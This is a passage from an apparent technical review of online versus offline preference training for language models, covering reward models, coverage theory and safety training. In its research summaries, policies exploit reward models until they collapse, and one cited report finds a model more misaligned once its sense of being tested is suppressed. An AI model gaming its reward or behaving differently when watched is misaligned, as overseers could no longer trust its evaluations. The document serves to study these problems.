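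An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. This may be partly because the agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as some of the losing responses did in training. If so, the test's wording happens to disadvantage the implicit models slightly, but the failure is still the kind we would expect from the token argument.

The same pattern appeared with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

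| Test after training on chat | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat responses | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat responses, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat responses, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| Chat responses, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Mathematics, from RewardBench | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Mathematics, from RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Code, from RewardBench | 0.754 | 0.830 |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on new and reworded chat responses. On new subjects, the implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones, averaging 0.720 against 0.621. Razin and colleagues consider new responses from the same dataset closer to a change of wording than to a change of subject, which would explain why the explicit models also did better on those.

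Training on RewardMATH instead gave similar results. On the other mathematics dataset, the explicit models still scored 0.988, while the implicit ones dropped to 0.515. On chat, both kinds scored close to chance or slightly below it. On code, the implicit models scored higher, at 0.740 to the explicit models' 0.604.

The implicit models' success on new subjects is hard to interpret because, on RewardBench's mathematics problems, they scored 0.737 after training on chat but only 0.515 after training on other mathematics. If they had learned to judge mathematics, training on it should have helped. The higher score may come from a surface difference between the right and wrong solutions in that test.

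Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on nearly every new dataset, which seems to conflict with these results. But their datasets were all chat, summaries, or questions and answers, whereas Razin and colleagues trained models on chat and tested them on mathematics and code. Together, the studies suggest that explicit reward models generalize better to new wording and neighboring subjects but have no general advantage on distant ones.

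Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models score the two responses in a pair further apart, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Razin and others had earlier proved that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when the scores of different responses are nearly equal. So an explicit reward model might help online training even where it is no more accurate.

Generalizing well across wording has a drawback when raters are biased. If they favor a confident tone, an explicit reward model may learn to reward confidence however it is phrased, while an implicit one may learn to reward the particular confident phrases in its data. These experiments did not test this, but it follows from the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe. If it does happen, online training would spread a rater's bias further.

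### Verifying without learning to generate

The network behind an implicit reward model is also a policy, and learning to produce good responses is harder than learning to recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that this added difficulty does not explain why implicit reward models are less accurate.

They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. To build an implicit verifier, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling affects all responses equally, so the implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by exactly δ. The chance of producing a correct response has hardly had to improve:

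$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With β at 0.1 and a margin of 1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the verifier's policy still needs around 45 million attempts to find one. The factor also stays the same as problems get larger, while the reference policy's chance of finding a solution may shrink exponentially.

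The theorem shows only that such a verifier exists, so Razin and colleagues checked whether training produces one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is generally hard to find but easy to check, since one only has to confirm that every step follows a link. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When the same model wrote a route for each network, including the training networks, none was valid.

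This weakens the simpler-reward explanation but does not refute it. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models were more accurate on summaries, and inferred that the reward was simpler to learn than the policy. Sensitivity to particular tokens also explains that finding, and Razin and colleagues have more direct evidence for this second explanation.

The explanation is mainly about policies, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between generating and verifying may still make policies trained with DPO differ from those trained online. In their own experiment, for example, DPO produced a model that judged routes very well but was useless as a policy. An online learner could in principle use such a model to reinforce valid routes, but it would first have to find one.

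Routes may also suit implicit reward models unusually well. A route is valid if every step is valid, and an implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, so a single bad step can lower the total. The quality of a summary may not split up this way, in which case an implicit reward model might need the extra data that Swamy and colleagues expect.

The tests with two-word summaries and word-overlap rewards measured the policies' own output, so Razin and colleagues' results don't directly weaken them. Sensitivity to tokens also doesn't obviously predict that online training would gain little on two-word summaries, because the theorem about unseen tokens concerns the shortest possible responses. But a dataset of two-word summaries may leave few good words unseen.

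### Labels for easy mathematics, answers to hard problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models generalize to harder problems. They used MATH, which contains competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Using only the easy problems, they trained models to write solutions and process reward models to score each step of a solution. They then used the reward models to improve solutions to the hard problems.

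They first did this without further training, by sampling many solutions to each problem and taking a vote on the final answer. Weighting each vote by the reward model's score worked better than counting votes equally, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems. Picking the highest-scoring solution did less well, and Sun and colleagues suspect overoptimization was the cause.

They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The two training sets were PRM800K, which has human labels for every step, and MetaMath, with step labels from Math-Shepherd that were estimated automatically. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

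| Training | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: easy | MetaMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Iterative DPO on easy questions, with the process reward model | 42.0 | 12.2 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| PPO on easy questions, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all questions, with the process reward model and the answers to easy questions | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
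| PPO on all questions, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |

The process reward model made it possible to train with PPO on hard questions without their answers, and accuracy on hard problems rose by 2.7 points with one training set and 1.1 with the other. The overall averages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so these gains amount to about 7 and 3 problems and could be partly luck. The same training raised accuracy on easy problems by 17 and 10 points.

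Oddly, when PPO also received the correct answers to the hard questions, but no process reward model, it did worse on hard problems than supervised fine-tuning alone. Rewards for correct final answers are crude, and they are rare for a policy that solves about one in eight hard problems. They can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The comparison is between feedback on steps and feedback on answers as much as between easy and hard labels, so it doesn't show that labels on easy tasks are better than labels on hard ones.

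The experiment also gives little evidence on whether online training generalizes to harder problems better than offline training does. Sun and colleagues classify iterative DPO as offline, but it works in rounds and is closer to what earlier sections called online DPO. With MetaMath, iterative DPO scored exactly the same as PPO, even though it trained only on easy questions. With PRM800K, it gained nothing on hard problems.

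Two features of the setup made generalization easier than it would be on tasks raters can't check. First, Sun and colleagues assume that people can supervise easy tasks well, and in PRM800K people had labeled every step, so the reward model learned from mostly reliable judgments. Second, they chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. This requires answers to the hard problems, which developers wouldn't have if nobody could solve them. Stopping in time is one of the main defenses against overoptimization, so having those answers may have improved the results.

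The hard problems were also fairly close to the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate only easy MetaMath solutions solved 30.0% of the whole test set, compared with 31.4% for one trained on solutions at every level. At 34 billion parameters, the figures were 32.2% and 35.4%. Level 5 problems take more steps and more insight than level 2 problems, but a valid algebraic step looks much the same in both. It's less clear what would carry over from short safety assessments to long ones, where the difficulty may lie in deciding which experiment matters.

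### When the easy labels are wrong too

The results so far assume that raters judge some things correctly. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed a harder test called weak-to-strong generalization. As Sun and colleagues describe it, a strong model trains on unreliable labels from a weak model. The weak model stands in for the human rater, and the strong model for a future AI system that has more knowledge than its raters. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can check whether the strong model ends up outperforming the weak one.

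The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% with correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 80% has recovered half of it, while one that copies the teacher perfectly has recovered none.

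A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining may already have taught it the concept the labels describe. A model that writes complicated code probably represents internally whether code follows its instructions, and even poor labels may be enough to elicit that knowledge. But the training loss rewards predicting the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the teacher's errors are random or systematic. If the teacher is wrong on a random 30% of examples, the correct rule fits the labels as well as any rule can. But if the mislabeled examples share a feature, such as a calm tone, a rule that includes the mistake fits the labels perfectly.

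The rough count of bits from earlier in the discussion of rater errors gives an idea of when the student switches. Correcting errors in 30% of the labels costs about 0.88 bits per label. If the teacher's flawed rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the truth does, the truth gives the shorter total description until there are about 1,130 labels. Beyond that, the flawed rule wins. (The 1,000 is again invented.)

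So extra labels can hurt when the wrong rule is more complicated than the right one, although they helped in the earlier case, where the wrong rule was simpler. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether to collect more labels or stop training early.

Human raters may be worse teachers than small models in this respect. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, including human mistakes, and may predict those mistakes easily. A few labels might then be enough to train it to predict what a person would approve rather than which answer is correct. Correcting human judgments matters most on the tasks where people are most consistently wrong.

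Online training increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, because the policy learns from the scores of a reward model that may have corrected the raters' errors or copied them.

### Reward models without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained process reward models without any labels. Their only source of judgment was a 14-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They inserted a plus sign after each step of a solution up to some point, then a minus sign, and measured the probability the language model assigned to those signs for each position of the minus sign. The most probable position is the model's estimate of where the first error occurs.

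Scoring several solutions together worked better than scoring them one at a time, because the earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for the later ones. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a process reward model to choose the error positions that gave the highest joint score. The joint score could be very high when every solution had the same mark, wherever the errors really were, so they had to add a correction for judgments that were consistent but wrong.

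On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, the method scored higher than the same language model judging each solution alone. The scores below combine accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

| Problems | Language model alone | Unsupervised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
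| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains were largest on the hardest problems, but so was the room for improvement, and even the better scores there are low.

The unsupervised reward model averaged 60.1% across three test sets when choosing the best of eight solutions. A reward model of the same design trained on human step labels averaged 60.0%, and eight other supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The labels seem to have added very little. None of these models was especially good, since perfect choices would have given 69.1%.

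The reinforcement learning results are more surprising. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5. They rewarded one for correct final answers and trained each of the other two with a different one of the two process reward models. The table gives average accuracy over the same three test sets.

| Policy | Correct final answers | Supervised reward model | Unsupervised reward model |
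|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, before collapse | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed too early to test | 48.6, before collapse |

In the runs that collapsed, the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. All three policies collapsed this way with the supervised reward model, one of them in under 50 training steps, but only the general-purpose 7B policy did with the unsupervised one. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why the unsupervised reward model was harder to exploit. The results do mean that a reward model's accuracy on labeled data is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation in online training.

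These results suggest that, in mathematics, the pretrained network already contains much of what a reward model needs. The preference data limit what a reward model can learn about the raters' preferences, as in the information argument from the start of the discussion, but a pretrained network may contain information about correct answers that the raters lack. DPO can also use this information because it starts from the same kind of network, but an explicit reward model may extract it better.

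These results don't show that a reward model can supervise a policy that knows more than it does. The scorer had 14 billion parameters and the policies had at most 7 billion, so the policies were the weaker models. An unsupervised scorer also relies only on the language model's own judgments. If the model consistently rates some invalid kind of argument as correct, scoring more solutions together won't expose the mistake, and there are no human labels to contradict it. Because the math problems had answers to check against, Gadetsky and colleagues could tell that a policy became more accurate before it collapsed.

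None of these experiments trains an online learner and an offline one on the same unreliable labels and then tests both on harder problems with known answers. Sun and colleagues' setup could easily be adapted to do this. One could corrupt the labels on the easy problems, at random in one version and in favor of confident-sounding solutions in another, then train one policy with DPO and another with PPO against a reward model, and decide when to stop training without using the answers to the hard problems. The second explanation predicts that PPO would keep its lead if the errors were random. If they were systematic, it predicts only that the reward model would apply what it had learned more widely, which could leave PPO further ahead or further behind.

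## The explanation from data coverage, and what it says about rater errors

The comparisons leave out most of the responses a policy could give, so a reward model has to extrapolate. The third explanation for the online advantage is that these gaps hurt offline training more than online training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in two theorems in *The Importance of Online Data*. They take the raters' reward as the target, but we can use the same mathematics to work out how much broader data would help when the raters are often wrong.

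### Two definitions of coverage

Assume that the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy. It has *global coverage* with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every possible policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

So no policy may give any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Say the reference policy answers the student with the late assignment politely 49% of the time, rudely 49% of the time, and with an invented family emergency 2% of the time. One possible policy always invents the emergency, 50 times as often as the reference policy does, so the constant is 50.

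In general, the constant is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, so it is enormous for real text. If the reference policy gives each token of a 50-token summary a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in $10^{15}$, and most possible summaries are far less likely.

*Coverage within a KL ball* is a weaker condition that requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some limit. If the limit in the email example is 0.084, no policy can invent the emergency more than about 10% of the time, and the constant falls to 5. Neither constant can be less than 1, because the reference policy is one of the policies and its ratio to itself is 1.

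A limit on the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small constant. Song and colleagues calculate that if the policy gives a response probability p, that response can be up to about $e^{\text{limit}/p}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With a limit of 5 and p = 1/2, that is about 22,000 times as likely. They therefore have to assume that the constant is reasonably small.

### A reply that no rater compared

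Suppose that the reference policy never invents an emergency, so no rater compares that reply with the other two. After training, DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.05 for both the polite reply and the rude one. The errors are equal, so the difference between the rewards is correct and the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the probability of each of these two replies is now its ideal value multiplied by $e^{-0.05/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, this factor is 0.61, and the missing 39% goes to the invented emergency. The reference policy gave that reply no probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

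Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can both fail like this whenever global coverage doesn't hold. An earlier example of DPO's failure, by Xu and colleagues (2024), relied on arbitrarily large errors in the implicit rewards. Here the implicit rewards are nearly right, and DPO still fails because its loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data. The proof shows that such a policy would fit the data well, but not that gradient descent will find it. Real reference policies also give every response some probability, so in practice the objective would be very low rather than infinitely low.

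Online training avoids this failure because the best policy for a learned reward multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. The exception would be a reward model that gave the third reply an unlimited score. Song and colleagues exclude this by assuming that all scores lie between −R′ and R′, which is reasonable because developers usually clip or normalize scores. The online policy's KL divergence is then at most 2R′/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such built-in limit, since $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ can grow indefinitely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ approaches zero.

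### The two guarantees

Let J be the expected reward minus the KL penalty, π* the policy that maximizes it, and ε the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constant factors, as the O means, Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{online}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

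where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the constant for a KL ball with the limit 2R′/β.

The proof has three steps. The trained policy is the best one for the learned reward, so it can fall short of π* only if the learned reward gives the wrong difference between π*'s responses and the trained policy's. The average error in this difference is at most the root mean square error. Each of the two policies gives any response at most C times as often as the reference policy does, so the mean squared error on pairs of their responses is at most C² times the error on pairs from the reference policy. Taking the square root gives a bound of C√ε.

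The KL ball contains only some of the possible policies, so $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, and the online guarantee is never worse than the offline one. It is hard to say how much better it is in practice. If R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, and $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for a ball that wide may also be huge.

These definitions also treat each response as a separate item, whereas a network can learn about one response from another. Song and colleagues described each of 100 made-up responses by 16 numbers that determined its reward. They then generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, none of which included the best response. Both DPO and an online method made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. When they repeated the experiment with 500 responses that shared no features,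 and compared only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of how good they were. So what a dataset covers depends partly on how the network represents responses, which makes this explanation harder to separate from the one about reward models generalizing better.

### A KL penalty on unlabeled samples

If DPO's problem is that nothing restrains the policy outside the data, one remedy is to apply the KL penalty to the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO. Each step trains the policy on a batch of labeled comparisons with the DPO loss, then samples new responses from it. These responses are used only to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so they need no labels, and HyPO uses no reward model.

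They tested it on the summarization task with Pythia models, using GPT-4 to compare summaries. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The 6-point gain at 2.8B is much larger than the variation between runs, but the 4-point gain at 1.4B is only about twice its standard error. Both methods used the same β, so a larger β or stopping training earlier might have given DPO some of the same benefit.

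For general chat, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, which may account for part of the difference. Its sampling takes a lot of compute, and training took 18 hours instead of 3.

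HyPO adds online samples but no judgments of them, so its gain can't come from a better scorer. This weakens the reply by Swamy and colleagues that coverage can't explain much because their online and offline runs used the same penalty. But HyPO did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of the benefit of online training, and suggest that the reward model may generalize better.

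### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested coverage by giving an offline learner all the data from an online run. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel them so that its judgments stood in for the raters'. They trained one policy offline on the relabeled comparisons and another online on its own responses, which were labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same comparisons. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss. On all four tasks, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate, as judged by the large preference model, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence.

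They then saved every pair of responses from the online run, with its label. An offline learner that receives these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs, which leaves coverage unchanged, and found that offline training on them was little better than on the original comparisons, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did not reduce performance, but enough shuffling reduced it considerably.

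Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because its data were too poor. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and had the large preference model label the pairs. Offline training on these much better responses improved only slightly on the starting policy. Pairs worked better when at least one of the two responses came from the starting policy.

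These results count against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which a policy needs only a broad enough set of responses somewhere in its data. Song and colleagues' theorems can't explain why order matters, since they assume that training has already fitted the rewards accurately. In practice, though, a comparison between two responses that the policy would almost never write may do little to change what it does write. Pairs from the final online policy are like this at the start of training, and shuffling spreads such pairs throughout training. So the data may need to cover what the policy is writing at the time. Consistent with this, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that DPO with only occasional refreshes of the model that writes the responses came close to fully online DPO, while offline DPO was well behind.

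Coverage explained more in some of Tang and colleagues' other experiments. When they replaced IPO with plain imitation of the winning response, offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between offline training on the shuffled pairs and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. All these models are small by current standards, so coverage may explain more of the gap today than it did in their main experiment.

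An experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation. Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of online DPO reached 72.7%. A third policy trained on the same responses as offline DPO, but its training targets included an explicit reward model's estimates of how likely each response was to win. It reached 68.0%, which is about half of online DPO's improvement. Swamy and colleagues' tests with ROUGE-L support the same conclusion.

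### Data that improve with the policy

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, explains mathematically why sampling from the current policy helps. It tracks how coverage changes during training, whereas earlier theory mostly treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting policy. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, and its responses cover the best policy's responses better. A second batch of the same size is therefore more informative than the first. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit that the batch size sets.

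The saving can be large. Say the starting coverage constant is 1,000, the best policy's parameters are at most 5 units from the starting policy's, and we want to get within 0.1. Leaving out constant factors and some logarithms, an offline learner needs at least $1{,}000/0.1^2$, or 100,000, comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about $1{,}000 \times \log(5/0.1)$, or 3,900. (Coverage here means how much the responses vary in the features that determine the reward, which is a looser requirement than a limit on every probability ratio.)

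The paper's experiments agree with this in direction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started at 32.0% and rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three online rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. In the summarization experiment, the policy kept improving over five online rounds, while five passes over the first round's data stopped helping early. But the online policy in that experiment also received fresh labels in every round, so it had about five times as many labels as the offline one.

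Like Shi and colleagues' result for online DPO, the theory assumes that every new comparison gets a label that follows the true preferences, so it doesn't explain why online training beats offline training without new human labels. Sampling also can't cover responses that the policy never generates. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly describes online preference optimization as mostly reshaping what a model already does.

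The January analysis predicts that a policy trained on labels from a flawed source will converge to that source's preferences. For a related method that learns from a reward model's scores, it proves that the final error is at most the largest of three terms. One term shrinks with more samples and another with more rounds. The third is the reward model's own error, which neither more samples nor more rounds can reduce.

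### What more coverage cannot fix

Song and colleagues' theorems lead to a similar conclusion about weak raters. There, ε is the error relative to the reward the raters have in mind. But the proof works for any target, so we can use the true reward instead, and ε then includes the raters' errors. More comparisons shrink the part of ε that comes from random rater errors, but not the part from systematic ones.

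Suppose that systematic rater error keeps the root mean square error in relative rewards at 0.1, however many comparisons the raters label. Ignoring other factors, improving coverage enough to cut the coverage constant from 50 to 5 lowers the bound from 5 to 0.5. But the constant cannot fall below 1, so getting the bound below 0.1 requires better labels.

Only errors in *relative* rewards matter. If raters sympathize with the student and overrate every reply by 2 points, the errors cancel when replies are compared. A 2-point bonus for inventing an emergency doesn't cancel, because only some replies get it. Narrow data can therefore hide a bias. If every response in the data is equally confident, raters' preference for confidence never affects a label, and broader data may raise the error above 0.1.

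The actual loss may be much smaller than the bounds. For example, suppose one response in 10,000 contains a fabricated statistic, and raters overrate such responses by 7 points but judge all others correctly. The root mean square error in relative rewards is then about 0.1. With a coverage constant of 50, the policy can fabricate statistics in at most 0.5% of its responses, so its average response is overrated by at most 0.035 points, far below the bound of 5.

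In other cases, even perfect coverage leaves a substantial loss. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the reference policy gives each equally often, and raters have compared the two a million times. The right answer is worth 1 point more, but the raters share a bias of 1.5 points toward the wrong one. With β at 0.5, a policy trained on the true reward would answer correctly 88% of the time, while one that perfectly fits the raters' comparisons would do so 27% of the time. Since nothing is missing from the data, online and offline training can both reach the second policy.

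Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) study wrong labels and coverage together in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They let an attacker alter a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including errors that all point in the same direction. (This ε is a share of the data, unlike the squared error above.) If the comparisons cover every feature that the reward depends on, the bound on their method's shortfall grows nearly in proportion to ε. Under weaker kinds of coverage, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. With 1% of comparisons altered, and other factors left out, the three bounds are roughly 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. Good coverage therefore limits the damage from a given share of wrong labels, but the terms that depend on ε don't shrink as the dataset grows.

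Their method ignores the labels that fit worst, so it can't handle a bias that most raters share. The method of Chen, Li and colleagues can't handle such a bias either.

Real preference data seem to contain systematic errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions instead of canceling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A verdict can therefore depend on which annotators are included, though the reversals don't show which verdicts were right.

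*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* also measured how online and offline DPO respond to wrong labels, though only random ones. A large reward model stood in for the raters, and the researchers flipped a share of its labels. The table gives average win rates in percent against the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses.

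| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Online DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 11.3 |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the online policy was much worse than the offline one and got worse with each round. Flipping that many labels at random shrinks each preference's distance from 50–50 to a tenth of its original size, so detecting the preference takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons. With the data available, the reward model's accuracy was probably close to chance, and online DPO used its outputs as firm labels for new responses. Better coverage of the policy's own responses did not help when the labels on them were this unreliable.

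### If coverage were the whole explanation

If coverage alone explained the online advantage, developers could make offline training match online training by collecting better data. The comparisons would need to include the responses a good policy might give and the bad ones a policy could drift into, and raters would need to label them correctly. The January 2026 analysis describes a way to choose half of the responses before training so that the comparisons are informative about every feature of the reward. Two rounds of DPO are then enough in theory, whatever the starting policy covers. This does not show whether developers can collect such data for safety training.

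This remedy depends on the quality of the labels. On a task that nobody can judge, developers can still gather a wide range of responses and pay people to compare them, and the resulting dataset will have excellent coverage by the formal definition. But the comparisons record which responses raters prefer, and those may not be the better ones. If the raters choose arbitrarily, the extra comparisons contain no information about which responses are better, and if the raters are biased, the comparisons can be worse than none.

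In the email example, the reference policy invents an emergency 2% of the time. If no rater ever compares that reply, a KL penalty on the policy's own samples pushes the policy to stay near 2%. Now suppose developers broaden the data to include the reply, and 80% of raters, not knowing that the emergency is fictional, prefer it to the polite one. With β at 0.5, fitting these labels multiplies the odds of the invented emergency over the polite reply by 16, from 2:49 to 32:49, so closing the gap in coverage makes the policy less honest.

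## When offline training would be enough for safety

Offline training is enough for safety if the resulting model behaves acceptably on the inputs it receives in deployment. Those inputs include prompts from people trying to make it misbehave and tasks that take hundreds of steps, so a good score on a test that resembles the training data isn't enough evidence that the model is safe. The model also has to stay useful, since a model that refused everything would pass most safety tests.

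Small failure rates add up in deployment. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that does something harmful at one step in 1,000 will do so in about 18% of tasks that take 200 steps.

Tests can also overstate a model's safety if the model recognizes them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

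### What the three explanations imply

Each explanation for why online training does better implies a condition under which offline training should do as well. These conditions are inferences, and the evidence below tests them only indirectly.

On the simpler-reward explanation, offline training falls behind because a policy has to take into account everything that could follow each token. Refusing is close to a single choice. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", little of what follows is likely to do harm. Online training should therefore gain little, as it did on two-word summaries. A long agentic task is different. If a model is moving a company's database to a new server, whether it was safe to delete a backup at step 12 may depend on what happens at step 40, so the explanation predicts that online training will keep its lead. (A cleverly disguised request can make even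 a refuse-or-comply decision hard, but it makes scoring the response hard too.)

The second explanation, that explicit reward models generalize better, implies that offline training needs an implicit reward that still holds when a reply is reworded. Suppose that before training, a model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time and otherwise complies, opening with "Sure" or "Of course" equally often. Every pair in the data has a refusal as the preferred reply and a "Sure" reply as the rejected one. If the reward for refusing is 1 point higher than for complying and β is 0.1, the best policy complies only 0.4% of the time.

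DPO fits the data by multiplying the odds of refusing over "Sure" by about 22,000. If each opening has its own output weight, training raises the weight for refusing, lowers the weight for "Sure" by the same amount, and leaves the weight for "Of course" unchanged. The trained model then still opens with "Of course" 25% of the time. If the implicit reward had been the same for "Sure" and "Of course", compliance would have fallen to 0.4%.

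The coverage explanation also suggests including "Of course" replies in the comparisons. More generally, the data should cover the responses this model might give. To train a refusal, developers can sample the model's replies to see how it tends to comply. That is much harder for long tasks because, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out, each choice changes the situations the model faces later. If one step in 100 takes the model somewhere no training example covers, 39% of 50-step tasks will include at least one such step.

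If one explanation fully accounted for online training's advantage, meeting its condition would be enough for offline training to match online training. There is some evidence for each explanation, so a cautious developer would want all three conditions to hold.

Matching online training doesn't help if online training is itself unsafe, so raters must also recognize the unsafe behavior. Both routes depend on this condition. *Returning to ARC* notes that even people who are optimistic about changing training to prevent malicious behavior typically expect the approach to fail when people can't recognize the behavior even after someone has pointed it out.

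| Condition | Refusing an openly harmful request | A long agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| Responding well is about as easy to learn as scoring responses | Probably | Probably not |
| The implicit reward survives rewording | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The data cover the responses the model might give | Achievable | Very hard |
| Raters recognize the unsafe behavior | Usually | Often not |

### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

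Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They treated the more helpful response as the winner if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They measured the results with two scoring models from the dataset's creators. The helpfulness scores below are relative to a model the same creators released, and higher is better.

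| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8 | −2.86 |
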